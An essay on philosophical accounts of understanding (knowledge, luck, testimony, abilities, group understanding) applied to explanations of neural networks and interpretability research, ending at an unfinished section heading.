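# Philosophical Accounts of Scientific Understanding Applied to Explanations of Neural Networks

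## What it means to understand something, and what a neural network gives us to understand

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than following rules that somebody wrote down. Networks can translate text, recognise images and hold conversations. The engineers who build a network can read every number inside it, but very often they still do not know why it does what it does. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond having information. Their examples are mostly gases, planets and house fires, but the debate also applies to neural networks, because what an explanation of a network has to provide depends on which view is right.

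### Units, weights and training

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) describes the parts of a neural network, the smallest of which is the unit, a simple calculation loosely inspired by the nerve cell. A unit receives numbers, called signals, along connections. Each connection has a weight, another number, which sets how much its signal counts. The unit multiplies each signal by its weight and adds up the results. If the sum passes a threshold, the unit sends out a signal of its own, called its activation. For example, if signals of 1 and 0.5 arrive over connections with weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so a unit with a threshold of 1 sends a signal and a unit with a threshold of 2 does not.

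Units form layers, and each layer passes its signals to others. In a network that sorts photographs into "cat" and "non-cat", the input layer takes in pixel values and the output layer has one unit for each label. Any layer between them is a hidden layer, and a "deep" network has at least two hidden layers. A language model works the same way with text, and its outputs are scores for what might come next.

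A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples and changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. By 2022, some networks already had hundreds of billions of connections (Fleisher 2022).

A network can be opaque simply because a company keeps its code secret, or because a person affected by a decision lacks the training to read the code. Engineers face a different problem. They know how the units function and connect and which algorithm set the weights, but, as Fleisher points out, they often cannot tell what any one unit or layer contributes to the result. Even a full list of these contributions might not be enough to understand the network, because the properties of the world that it tracks are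 likely to be complex and may look arbitrary to a human reader.

### What interpretability researchers offer

Interpretability research tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the causal workings inside them. Philosophers largely agree that a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. But interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

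The usual building block is the feature, a pattern of activity inside the network that researchers take to stand for something. Early work on image networks found units that seemed to respond to a single visual property, such as redness or a vertical edge. Barez and colleagues recount similar finds in text networks, where individual units tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In larger networks, individual units mostly don't match single properties, and many researchers now think that a feature is typically a pattern across many units. By mid-2024, researchers could extract such patterns from models with billions of weights. Williams and colleagues warn that people in the field also use "feature" for the thing in the world, such as the edge itself, and often talk past one another as a result.

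A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out some piece of its behaviour. In language models, components called induction heads belong to a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit raises the score of "Lovelace" when "Ada" next appears. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides this kind of research into two phases. Researchers first look for the smallest part of the network responsible for the behaviour, then try to say in human terms what each component of that part does.

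Much of the evidence comes from interventions. A researcher switches a component off (ablation), replaces its activity with activity from another run (patching) or pushes the activity in a chosen direction (steering), then observes the effect on the output. The results support claims about features and circuits, but they are also informative on their own, since someone who knows that steering in a certain direction makes a model more polite has learned something about the model.

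A surrogate is a second, simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the network closely enough that people can use it to reason about the network. Building one does not require examining the inside of the network. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple linear equation to the network's behaviour around a single case. A surrogate does not calculate the way the network does and sometimes gives a different answer, so it may not explain the network at all.

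### Understanding why, and understanding a thing

A person may want to know why a network rejected one loan application, or may want to understand the network itself. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, draw the same distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* uses "understanding-why" for understanding why something is so, such as why a house burnt down. "Objectual understanding" is understanding a whole thing or subject. Jonathan Kvanvig's example is understanding the presidency, or politics, and Stephen Grimm suggests that the object in such cases is something like a system whose parts depend on one another. A neural network is a very good example of such a system.

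Someone can understand a network's decision without understanding the network as a whole, and vice versa. An applicant who learns that the network would have approved the loan at a slightly higher income understands something about why it rejected the application, and may know nothing about layers or weights. An engineer who has worked on the same network for years may be unable to explain that decision.

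Understanding-why and objectual understanding also seem to differ in how much error they tolerate. Most philosophers hold that understanding-why is factive, meaning it requires truth. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a householder blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused, and so does not understand why the house burnt down. Similarly, someone who thinks a network labelled an image "cat" because of the ears, when it was responding to the sofa, does not understand why it gave that label. It is less clear how much error objectual understanding tolerates. If one false belief about a subject ruled it out, hardly any expert would understand anything, and people commonly say that one person understands a subject better than another.

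Understanding comes in degrees and along more than one dimension. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, illustrates this with the personal computer. One owner knows the hardware, another knows a particular program, and most people use the machine without any idea of how it works inside. All of them understand something about it, so the useful question is which aspects each person understands and how well.

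### The thing understood and its representation

A visitor who uses a map of Midtown Manhattan to grasp how the streets and landmarks are laid out comes to understand Midtown, not the map. The philosopher John Greco calls Midtown the object of understanding and the map its vehicle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) adds the example of a fuel gauge, through which a driver forms a belief about the petrol but usually not about the gauge. The map becomes the object when someone studies the map itself, such as its colours and typefaces.

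In Greco's terms, a circuit diagram or a surrogate model is a vehicle of understanding, and the network is its object. The two are easy to confuse when the vehicle is pleasant to work with, and a researcher can know a tidy diagram thoroughly and still be wrong about the network. Vehicles need not be pictures or sentences in the head. Some philosophers think a person can grasp causal structure directly, by handling a thing and noticing what it does, and a researcher who spends months intervening on a model may be doing something similar.

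Networks complicate this because a network can itself be a map. Fleisher explains that a cat classifier is meant to model a real relation between how a picture looks and the probability that it shows a cat. Similarly, scientists train networks on proteins or the weather because they want to understand proteins or the weather. However, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, though it grants that a network may be useful to scientists who cannot explain how it reaches its results.

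Taking a network apart may not explain the phenomenon it models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that a mechanism found inside a model can suggest testable hypotheses about the world, but that establishing what the mechanism reveals about the world takes evidence from outside interpretability. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for not knowing how a model connects to the phenomenon it is about. As far as one can tell, someone could know exactly how a network computes its storm forecasts and learn little about storms. The main concern here is understanding the network itself.

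### How philosophers stopped distrusting the word

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science were somewhat uneasy about the concept of understanding because it seemed to invite subjectivity. An explanation relates two things, such as a theory and a phenomenon. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) observes that understanding also requires a third, a person who understands.

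In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) wanted an account of explanation that would hold for everyone. On their model, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and a statement of the particular conditions. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, and both movements follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the heat reaches the glass before the mercury. For Hempel and Oppenheim, "understanding" in a respectable sense means showing that the event is a case of some general regularity. They argue that a sound explanation neither needs a feeling of familiarity nor gets any support from one. The law of gravitation, for example, explains falling bodies even though it is less familiar than they are. Some biologists used to account for living things by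 a "vital force", which felt familiar, but they offered no laws about this force and no way to test for it.

By that standard, an engineer with a full list of a network's weights is well placed to explain its output. The input gives the particular conditions, and the output follows by arithmetic from the weights and the rules of calculation. These serve as the laws, though only loosely, since they describe a single artefact. If the engineer still does not understand why the network produced the output "cat", then understanding requires more than deduction.

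Carl Hempel wrote that a deductive explanation gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, replied that expecting an event is different from understanding it. A falling barometer gives good grounds for expecting a storm but no insight into why storms happen. A neural network's weights, unlike the barometer, do produce the outcome, but an engineer who works through billions of multiplications by hand may still learn what output to expect and not much else.

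Friedman also thought that the worry about subjectivity came from confusing two meanings of "pragmatic", which can mean "to do with people's thoughts" or "varying from one person to the next". Rational belief is pragmatic in the first sense but not the second, because a claim that is rational to believe on certain evidence is rational for anyone who has that evidence. Understanding could be objective in the same way. Friedman proposed that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases does this by deriving several separate gas laws from the mechanics of molecules.

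J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that philosophers should drop the notion of understanding from the theory of explanation because it is irrelevant to knowledge and possibly dangerous. There is good experimental evidence that the feeling of understanding misleads people. Ylikoski describes studies by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, who asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood various devices. The participants then had to explain how the devices worked, answer an expert's diagnostic questions and read an expert's explanation, re-rating their original knowledge after each step. The ratings dropped sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they had known. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately.

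Keil suggests that one cause is the rush of insight people get when they see what a part is for, such as the brakes of a car, and wrongly assume they also understand the levels beneath. The same could easily happen to a researcher who has just given a feature a name in plain English.

Henk de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, answered Trout's challenge by separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. He argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding, so its unreliability is no reason to give up on understanding. In his view, genuine understanding depends on skills and on theories that are intelligible to the people who use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this distinction with helping to make possible the surge of work that followed. Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm, however, both argued that the "aha" experience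 has some value as a guide, and the volume containing de Regt (2025), *Understanding in science and beyond*, also includes chapters in favour of a phenomenal theory, which ties understanding to conscious experience. Even so, only a very strong version of such a theory would make a researcher's satisfaction with an explanation count as evidence that the network works that way.

### How much of a network one must grasp

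If the feeling of understanding cannot settle when a person has understood enough of a network, we need another criterion. One answer is that knowing the right explanation is enough, which would make understanding a kind of knowledge. Catherine Elgin, de Regt and others look for abilities, such as applying what one has grasped to new cases, as a mechanic does with an unfamiliar engine. Grimm looks for a grasp of what depends on what, which lets one anticipate whether and how a change in one part will alter the others. Philosophers impressed by how much science achieves with deliberate simplifications accept a partly false model if it is good enough for the purpose. One could also hold that nobody understands a network without having surveyed all its mechanisms.

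Interpretability researchers split in a similar way. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" orientation, which seeks complete mechanistic understanding, and a "pragmatic" one, which aims for interventions that make models safer and tests those interventions on stand-in tasks. A pragmatic researcher who can predict what a model will do and intervene when it goes wrong might never feel the need for a complete account.

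## Whether being told the right explanation is enough

On the simplest account, understanding is a kind of knowledge. Aristotle held that to understand why something is so is to know its cause. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton agreed, describing understanding as "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes" (quoted in Grimm 2006, *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*). *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* (Hannon 2021) gives the example of a cook whose eyes are watering because of onions. On this account, knowing that the onions are the cause is enough for the cook to understand why.

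Reductionism is the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. If it is right, a researcher can make someone understand a network's output just by telling them the correct explanation, as long as the listener has good reason to believe it.

There are good arguments for reductionism, the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, justification and truth. Understanding seems to require something close to all three, since a person has to accept some picture of the thing, have reasons for it and get the facts right. Paulina Sliwa also points out that "I understand why the bridge fell, but I don't know why it fell" sounds wrong, and sees no obvious way to explain the oddness away. Critics of reductionism mostly rely on cases in which someone seems to have one without the other, because they learned the explanation from another person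 or came across it by luck.

### The child and the faulty wiring

Duncan Pritchard's best-known case against reductionism concerns another house fire. The argument goes as follows:

1. A parent correctly tells a young child that their house burned down because of faulty wiring, and the child has good reason to trust the parent.
2. The child therefore knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and so knows why it burned down.
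3. The child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, and so does not understand why the house burned down.
4. Therefore a person can know why something happened without understanding why.

Alison Hills gives a similar case in ethics. Someone's parents tell them that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. That person now knows why it is right, but may be unable to judge a case where the sacrifice is larger or the need less pressing.

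Grimm defends reductionism, but first presents a harder version of the problem. In one example, all the gauges on a driver's 1991 Volkswagen are dead, and a mechanic blames the ignition switch. The driver has an excellent reason to believe this but no idea how a bad switch could have that effect. Learning a few more facts may not be enough. A teacher could tell a student that a certain proof explains a theorem, then that the key is that one quantity is divisible by another, and so on through every detail. The student could accept each statement on trust and still not see how the theorem depends on any of it.

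One reductionist reply, which Grimm gave in 2014, is that the child does not really know why the house burned down either. Another is that the child may understand, but only a little. A referee made this point to Grimm about the driver, who at least understands that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. Similarly, the child could probably say that sound wiring would have saved the house.

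Kareem Khalifa builds his account of understanding on this idea that the difference is one of degree. On his account, someone has minimal understanding of a fact if they correctly believe that something explains it. Their understanding improves as they learn more of the "explanatory nexus", meaning the correct explanations of the fact and how those explanations relate to one another. It also improves as their grasp of these explanations comes to resemble scientific knowledge, which scientists gain by testing rival explanations and discarding the ones that fail.

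Khalifa replies to Pritchard that a fire inspector can do things the child cannot, such as recognising another house at risk, but also knows far more about how worn insulation lets wires overheat and about the evidence against a lightning strike or a stray cigarette. Khalifa argues that this better explanatory knowledge already covers whatever Pritchard thinks is missing. He accepts that understanding involves abilities, such as using concepts correctly and evaluating explanations, but calls them "especially unspecial" because ordinary knowledge needs them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point from Emily Sullivan, that even to know a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to notice when it is not.

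Grimm's student is still a problem for this reply, because the teacher has already supplied the additional facts. Grimm's own solution is that some beliefs are "thicker" than others. A person who accepts on a teacher's authority that 2 + 2 = 4 knows it, but not in the same way as someone who sees that it must be true. For Grimm, understanding is the thicker kind of knowledge, which includes the ability to say how a change in one thing would change another.

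The dispute is smaller than it first looks, because neither Grimm nor Khalifa thinks that a person who can only repeat a true explanation understands much. Both think something has to be added, and they disagree mainly about how to classify it. Reductionists can keep the word "knowledge", but Grimm does so only by counting the grasp as part of the knowledge.

### The auditor and the engineer

Suppose a chatbot refuses to say how to dispose of old fireworks. A researcher finds that a feature for explosives was active, switches it off and gets a helpful answer. The researcher tells an auditor, correctly, that this feature caused the refusal. The auditor still doesn't know whether the chatbot would also refuse to explain how fireworks get their colours.

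Pritchard would presumably say that the auditor knows why the chatbot refused but does not understand why. Khalifa would grant the auditor minimal understanding, which seems to me a fair description only as long as the understanding stays minimal.

The auditor can at least say that the chatbot would have answered with the feature switched off. But they cannot connect the feature to prompts, because they don't know which words activate it, how active it has to be, or whether other parts of the network can cause a refusal without it. The researcher could find out each of these things and tell the auditor, which favours Khalifa's view. A list of prompts and responses would not help in the same way, because the auditor could not use it to work out the response to a prompt that was not listed.

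Like the engineer who worked through the multiplications by hand, another engineer might be able to calculate the chatbot's response to any prompt from its weights but be unable to say why it refused. This case is awkward for Lipton's slogan, because the engineer seems to know every cause inside the network.

Khalifa could reply that the engineer lacks explanatory knowledge. A person can know all the numbers without knowing that one pattern among them, the feature for explosives, made the difference to the refusal. Christoph Kelp's definition of maximal understanding also requires knowledge to be well connected as well as comprehensive. But if the researcher tells the engineer about the feature, the engineer will know both the weights and the explanation, and may still be no better able than Grimm's student to see how the weights give rise to what the explanation describes.

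The engineer needs an account of how the weights produce the feature and how the feature produces the refusal, in a form that helps with the next prompt without repeating the whole calculation. Reductionism can accommodate this case only if the knowledge in question is knowledge a person can use on new cases. Having a correct sentence about the network, or a full list of its contents, doesn't guarantee that a person can do this.

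### Being right by luck

Jonathan Kvanvig's argument against reductionism starts from a history book:

1. A reader happens to pick up an accurate book on why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America, when nearly every other book within reach is wrong.
2. The reader could so easily have ended up with false beliefs that they do not know why the Comanche dominated the plains.
3. The reader nevertheless sees how the facts fit together and can answer questions about them, and so understands why.
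4. Therefore understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

For Kvanvig, luck in acquiring beliefs doesn't affect whether a reader understands, as long as the beliefs are true and fit the reader's evidence. He even allows that a reader could gain understanding from a book full of errors if dyslexia happened to turn every error into a truth.

Pritchard accepts less luck than this. He thinks a person can still understand something in cases of "environmental luck", where they rely on a good source surrounded by bad ones, but not when they rely on a story that somebody made up to deceive people and that happens to be true.

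Grimm replies that luck threatens understanding in the same way that it threatens knowledge. In one of Grimm's cases, a drug makes Albert hallucinate that his dog has bumped into a table and knocked over a vase. By coincidence, this is what is happening in front of him. Albert identifies the right cause, but the drug could just as easily have made him see a cat or a Frisbee knock over the vase, and Grimm thinks Albert does not understand why it fell.

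In another case, Becky sees a blacksmith hit a chestnut on an anvil, and the chestnut shatters. The blacksmith usually heats the anvil until the chestnut is about to burst, and times the hammer to graze it at that moment. This time the anvil is cold and the hammer does shatter the chestnut. Becky gets the cause right, but she would have got it wrong on 99 visits out of 100.

Grimm asks where the history book's author got the explanation. If the author guessed, or generalised from a single example, then the author does not understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and it is hard to see how a reader could understand it from the book. If the author is a real expert and only the other books are bad, Grimm thinks the reader may well have knowledge too. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random and only one book gives the right capital of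 Austria. When people are asked which child knows the capital, they tend to choose the one whose book said "Vienna".

Some experimental evidence supports part of Grimm's reply. Hannon describes a study in which Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo gave people one of four versions of Becky's story and asked them to rate either her knowledge or her understanding. Knowledge and understanding ratings did not differ significantly in any version, so people seem to treat the two alike. But luck made little difference to either rating, which counts against Grimm's verdict that Becky lacks both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the experimental support for lucky understanding as mixed.

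The same thing can happen with a network. A tool that names features automatically might be wrong nine times out of ten but correctly name the feature for explosives. An auditor who trusts the tool then has a true explanation of the refusal. Kvanvig could credit the auditor with understanding if the rest of the auditor's account fits together, while Grimm would not. Becky's situation also has a counterpart, since a feature may be active whenever a model refuses even though another component usually causes the refusal.

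A true explanation is equally useful for predicting what the chatbot does next, however the auditor came by it. But if the tool was right only by luck, it will probably be wrong about the next feature, and the auditor will believe it anyway. So Kvanvig may be right about a single explanation, but an auditor usually relies on the same method for many explanations, and then the method's reliability matters a great deal.

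### Explanations written by AI systems

The researcher who explains the refusal might itself be an AI system. Philosophers already disagreed about whether one person can pass understanding to another. Myles Burnyeat held that a speaker who expresses knowledge often passes it to the listener, but that this does not normally happen with understanding. Linda Zagzebski argues that people have to see connections for themselves. Hills argues that understanding is a skill, which nobody can pass on in a sentence.

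On the other side, Grimm points out that if a friend is late and blames the traffic, the listener seems to understand at once. Kenneth Boyd argues that this works when the listener already has the right background knowledge. He adds that people can pass on knowledge even though each person has to do their own believing. This seems right about traffic, because nearly everyone knows how traffic makes people late, but few people have similar background knowledge about the inside of a neural network.

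In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue that being given an explanation by an AI system is not enough for a person to understand. They mention the AI-generated mathematical manuscripts and supporting proof material that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. In response, the Association for Human Mathematics called for a vision of science centred on human understanding. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone understanding why the theorem holds.

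A reader who follows each step of an AI-written proof is better off than Grimm's student, who only accepts the steps, because the reader sees that each line follows from the ones before. Following a short proof this way amounts to checking it. In a very long proof, the reader may have to trust that the earlier parts were sound, and may never see why the proof proceeds as it does.

Following the steps of an explanation of a network does not verify it, even when the explanation is short. Suppose an AI system reports that a feature responds to words about explosives, that switching the feature off removes the network's refusal, and that the feature therefore caused the refusal. A reader can easily follow this reasoning without being able to confirm that anyone ran the experiment properly, or at all.

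If the system is reliable and the reader has good reason to trust it, the reader comes to know the cause. They may also gain some understanding, depending on how much they can do with the links they have followed. But they do not gain the ability to tell whether the explanation is right or merely plausible. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) similarly distinguishes comprehension (the ability to explain claims and their limitations) from critical assessment (the ability to challenge claims and reject them when necessary).

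An example from Grimm fits the case where the AI system is unreliable. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of an accurate book about the Comanche. Grimm thinks its readers would understand the logic of the story, or perhaps how things fit together for some possible tribe, but nothing about the actual Comanche. Likewise, a reader of a well-written but baseless explanation might understand how a network of that kind could work, but nothing about the network being explained.

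How the system helps also matters. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted AI assistance, and another in which a carefully structured AI tutor helped students learn. These studies concern particular tasks and groups, so they don't show whether AI explanations generally help or harm understanding.

### Testing people and machines with the same questions

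If understanding shows itself in what a person can do, it should be possible to test whether any has passed from an AI system to a reader. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose a test that would apply to both. The group, which includes Henk de Regt, would measure how well someone understands a phenomenon with three kinds of question:

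- What-questions ask for relevant information, such as the charge of the electron.
- Why-questions ask for an explanation that is consistent and fits the evidence.
- W-questions ask how things would have been different under different circumstances.

Barman and colleagues argue for testing behaviour because we already do this with people: examiners set questions and exercises and do not inspect students' brains. They see no reason why understanding should require human inner workings, so they reject the argument that a language model cannot understand anything because it only guesses the next word.

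They also deny that understanding resembles knowledge. Scientists seem to gain understanding from idealised models and false theories, whereas knowledge requires truth. The standards for understanding vary between disciplines and periods, which would be odd if it were a kind of knowledge. And someone can know facts about a phenomenon without understanding why it occurs. A reductionist like Khalifa would not accept this last point as it stands, because knowing an explanation is more than knowing a collection of facts.

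The questions distinguish the earlier cases quite well. The auditor can answer a why-question about the refusal but fails the w-question about the colours of fireworks. The engineer can answer any what-question about the weights but has no useful answer to the why-question. With unlimited time, the engineer could get many w-questions right by calculation alone, so a test would need to limit the time or ask for reasons. Barman and colleagues keep all three kinds of question because someone who fails the w-questions may still have a less sophisticated form of understanding.

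They also suggest using such questions to improve an earlier proposal by Krenn and colleagues, in which a machine shows its understanding by teaching a student. A reader could answer questions about a network before and after reading an AI-written explanation, and the improvement would give some measure of what the reader had learned from it.

### Whether an AI system can have the understanding it gives

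Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, argues that AI can increase people's pragmatic understanding but cannot have any itself. Stuart defines pragmatic understanding as having the skills to manipulate a system successfully for some goal and deserving credit for gaining those skills. Unlike an ability, a skill must be learned and under the person's control. For example, seeing an X-ray image is an ability most people have, while finding tumours in one is a skill that radiologists learn.

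The argument then continues roughly as follows. To deserve credit for a skill, an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them. Current algorithms meet neither condition. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence without being aware of what a protein is, and it has no purposes or intentions of its own. So it has no pragmatic understanding. Because grasping an explanation is also a skill, at least in many scientific cases, AI systems will often lack the other kinds of understanding too.

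Stuart therefore objects that the benchmark tests for abilities but cannot show whether the agent has earned them. The benchmark also requires a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, and Stuart doubts that behaviour can reveal what an AI system represents.

The argument depends mostly on the requirement of credit, which is open to question. Stuart wants to exclude cases like ordinary eyesight, which nobody would call understanding. But if someone were born able to explain and repair any engine, it would be strange to deny that they understood engines because they had never practised. Stuart also relies on what is described as the majority view about AI and responsibility, and admits that this view is contentious. AlphaFold is a fairly easy case, but it is harder to be sure about systems that design experiments and carry them out semi-autonomously, which Stuart mentions only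 as tools.

The positive half of the argument does not depend on any of this. A person who learns to use an AI system well gains skill with the system and, through it, with whatever they are studying. By this standard, an auditor who uses an AI system to try out prompts on a chatbot and switch its features on and off would gain some pragmatic understanding of the chatbot, much more than an auditor who only reads the system's report.

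### Whether a group can understand what no member does

A large network may be too much for any one person to understand, so it matters whether a research group can understand one collectively. *How Intellectual Communities Progress* (2020) describes a view on which a group can know something because the members working on it know it. That view would cover a laboratory where only one specialist understands a circuit. It doesn't settle whether a group can understand a network when no member understands the whole.

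In *Group Understanding*, Boyd sets out the main positions on whether groups can understand things. Nihilists hold that groups understand things only metaphorically. On a deflationary account, a group understands something when all or most of its members do. On an inflationary account, a group's understanding does not depend only on whether its members understand.

Boyd finds two problems with the deflationary account. Two historians might disagree about why Rome fell, one blaming barbarian invasions and the other corruption, when in fact either would have been enough. Each understands something about the fall of Rome, but together they can't offer a consistent explanation.

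The other problem is how to combine the members' beliefs. Suppose that features for explosives and for illegal activity jointly caused a refusal. One researcher accepts only the explosives feature as a cause, another accepts only the illegal-activity feature, and a third accepts both. The group seems to have the whole explanation because a majority accepts each cause, but it also seems to lack it because only one member accepts both.

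An inflationary account of group understanding avoids having to count how many members understand, but it faces what Boyd calls the problem of distributed grasping. Understanding requires someone to grasp how the parts of an explanation fit together, and it is hard to see how a group could grasp this if none of its members do.

Boyd argues that a group grasps something when its members rely on one another, each contributing part of the explanation and recognising that they could not reach the goal alone. Boyd imagines two garages. In the first, specialists in engines, brakes and wheels work in sequence and trust one another. In the second, equally good specialists communicate little and constantly recheck one another's work. If a combined fault in the brakes and wheel alignment makes a car noisy, the specialists at either garage may stop the noise, but only those at the first could say what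 caused it.

Boyd is surely right that members have to communicate, since otherwise nobody will notice a problem that lies between two specialties. Trust is a more doubtful requirement, because rechecking a colleague's work is usually good in science and is one of the main ways to find out whether an explanation was right only by luck.

One might also object that Boyd's garage produces understanding without having any. Boyd replies that no individual mechanic has all the relevant understanding, so the group must have it. Ludwig rejects this kind of inference in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*. When several people together solve a problem that none of them could have solved alone, there need not be a further agent, the group, that solved it.

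Zhu and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining collective understanding as a capacity that does not require a group mind. A group has it when its members understand different parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can keep all this going as people leave or evidence changes. For example, a team would have this capacity if one member could say which features a new prompt would activate, another could say what those features would do, and together they could predict and explain the response.

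The case is less clear when an AI system supplies one of the parts. On Stuart's account, a laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding if some of its human members have the relevant skills and deserve credit for them. A team studying a neural network might qualify in the same way while relying on an AI system for a step that no human member can follow. The team might predict the network's behaviour very well without having anyone who could notice an error in that step. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* argues that the check must not rest wholly on AI systems until people can independently confirm that those systems are reliable and aligned, and that until then it needs humans who understand.

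## Understanding as a set of abilities

A person can learn a correct explanation by heart and still not understand it. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports that virtually all philosophers accept this, and that they commonly attribute it to a missing reasoning ability. They disagree about which ability is missing. Some think it is the ability to come up with explanations, and others think it is the ability to judge an explanation against its rivals. The most popular answer is the ability to work out from an explanation what would have happened if things had been different.

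### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gives the most detailed list of what a person who understands why something is so can do. Call the fact p and the reason for it q. When the chatbot refused to say how to dispose of old fireworks, p was the refusal and q was the activity of the feature for explosives. Hills also uses a similar fact, p′, with a similar reason, q′. Here p′ could be a refusal to describe how quarries blast rock, and q′ the activity of the same feature on that prompt. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who understands why p can:

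1. follow another person's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude from q that p, or that p is probable (they hear that the feature is active and expect a refusal)
4. conclude from q′ that p′, or that p′ is probable (they expect a refusal on the quarry prompt too)
5. give the right explanation, q, when they learn that p (they see the refusal and point to the feature)
6. give the right explanation, q′, when they learn that p′ (they do the same for the quarry prompt)

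Hills calls this "cognitive control" over the relation between the reason and the fact. All six abilities are necessary, though a person can have each to a greater or lesser degree, and some cases may require more.

Whether someone passes this test depends largely on how much p′ may differ from p. An auditor who knows only that this feature caused the refusal would probably pass with the quarry prompt, because it is so similar to the original. But suppose a new prompt activates the explosives feature only weakly and also activates a feature for safety advice. The researcher may know what to expect, while the auditor can only guess. Hills can say that the auditor has the fourth ability to a low degree, which seems about right.

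Understanding also depends on the level of explanation. Hills notes that one could explain somebody's choice of a blue box in terms of their desires or their neurons. Similarly, a researcher could have all six abilities for explanations in terms of features but none for explanations in terms of weights.

Emily Sullivan thinks the fourth and sixth abilities add nothing to ordinary knowledge, because anyone who knows something would also have been right in slightly different circumstances. For example, a homeowner who knows that old batteries set fire to a cardboard box would also have been right if the batteries had set fire to a pile of newspapers instead.

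This reply seems to conflate being right because one was told the truth with being right because one worked it out. A child who relies on a truthful parent would also have been told the truth about the newspapers, and so would have been right about them, but could not have worked it out. Whether someone knows a fact depends on how they came to believe it, whereas Hills's abilities concern what they can do once they believe it.

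Sullivan is more convincing on the difference between intellectual and practical abilities. A person can understand why a potter has to centre the clay on the wheel without being able to do it. An auditor could likewise understand why switching off a feature changes a chatbot's answer without being able to write the code that switches it off. Nothing on Hills's list requires a person to change anything, so it fits an auditor better than it fits an engineer.

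### Theories that people can use

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) gives the best-known ability account of understanding in science. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing exact calculations. De Regt also expects an acceptable theory to fit the evidence and be consistent.

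For example, suppose someone heats a gas in a sealed container. A person familiar with the kinetic theory can see that the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. A student who can only put numbers into the gas equation will get a more exact answer but does not pass this test.

The criterion explains quite well what is wrong with the engineer who works out a network's output from its weights. The engineer can get every consequence, but only by calculation. By contrast, a researcher who knows about induction heads, the components that help a language model continue repeated patterns, can see straight away that if an invented name appears twice in a text, the model will tend to complete it the second time. However, this theory covers only one circuit, and the weights may be the only complete theory anyone has of a whole language model.

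A theory may be intelligible to one person but not to another. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists value different qualities in a theory, and their skills determine which qualities help them. The main ones are that people can visualise the theory, that it appeals to causes and that it unifies different phenomena. Standards of intelligibility also change over time. Seventeenth-century physicists generally thought that only a mechanics of bodies in contact was intelligible, but after Newton's success physicists came to treat gravity acting at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

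Critics have used this history against the account. Christiaan Huygens and Newton disagreed about what a good theory of gravity should look like, yet they could follow each other's positions qualitatively and quantitatively. This is a problem if scientists can only understand theories that have the qualities they prefer. It is less of a problem for the criterion itself, because Huygens could apparently see what followed from Newton's theory regardless of whether he liked it. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can learn to use a way of describing networks that they consider misguided.

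The criterion describes one way a theory can be intelligible and allows for others. The review treats it as a test for the quantitative physical sciences, so it may need adjusting for neural networks, where the most useful description is often a diagram with a few labels.

### Changing the picture in one's head

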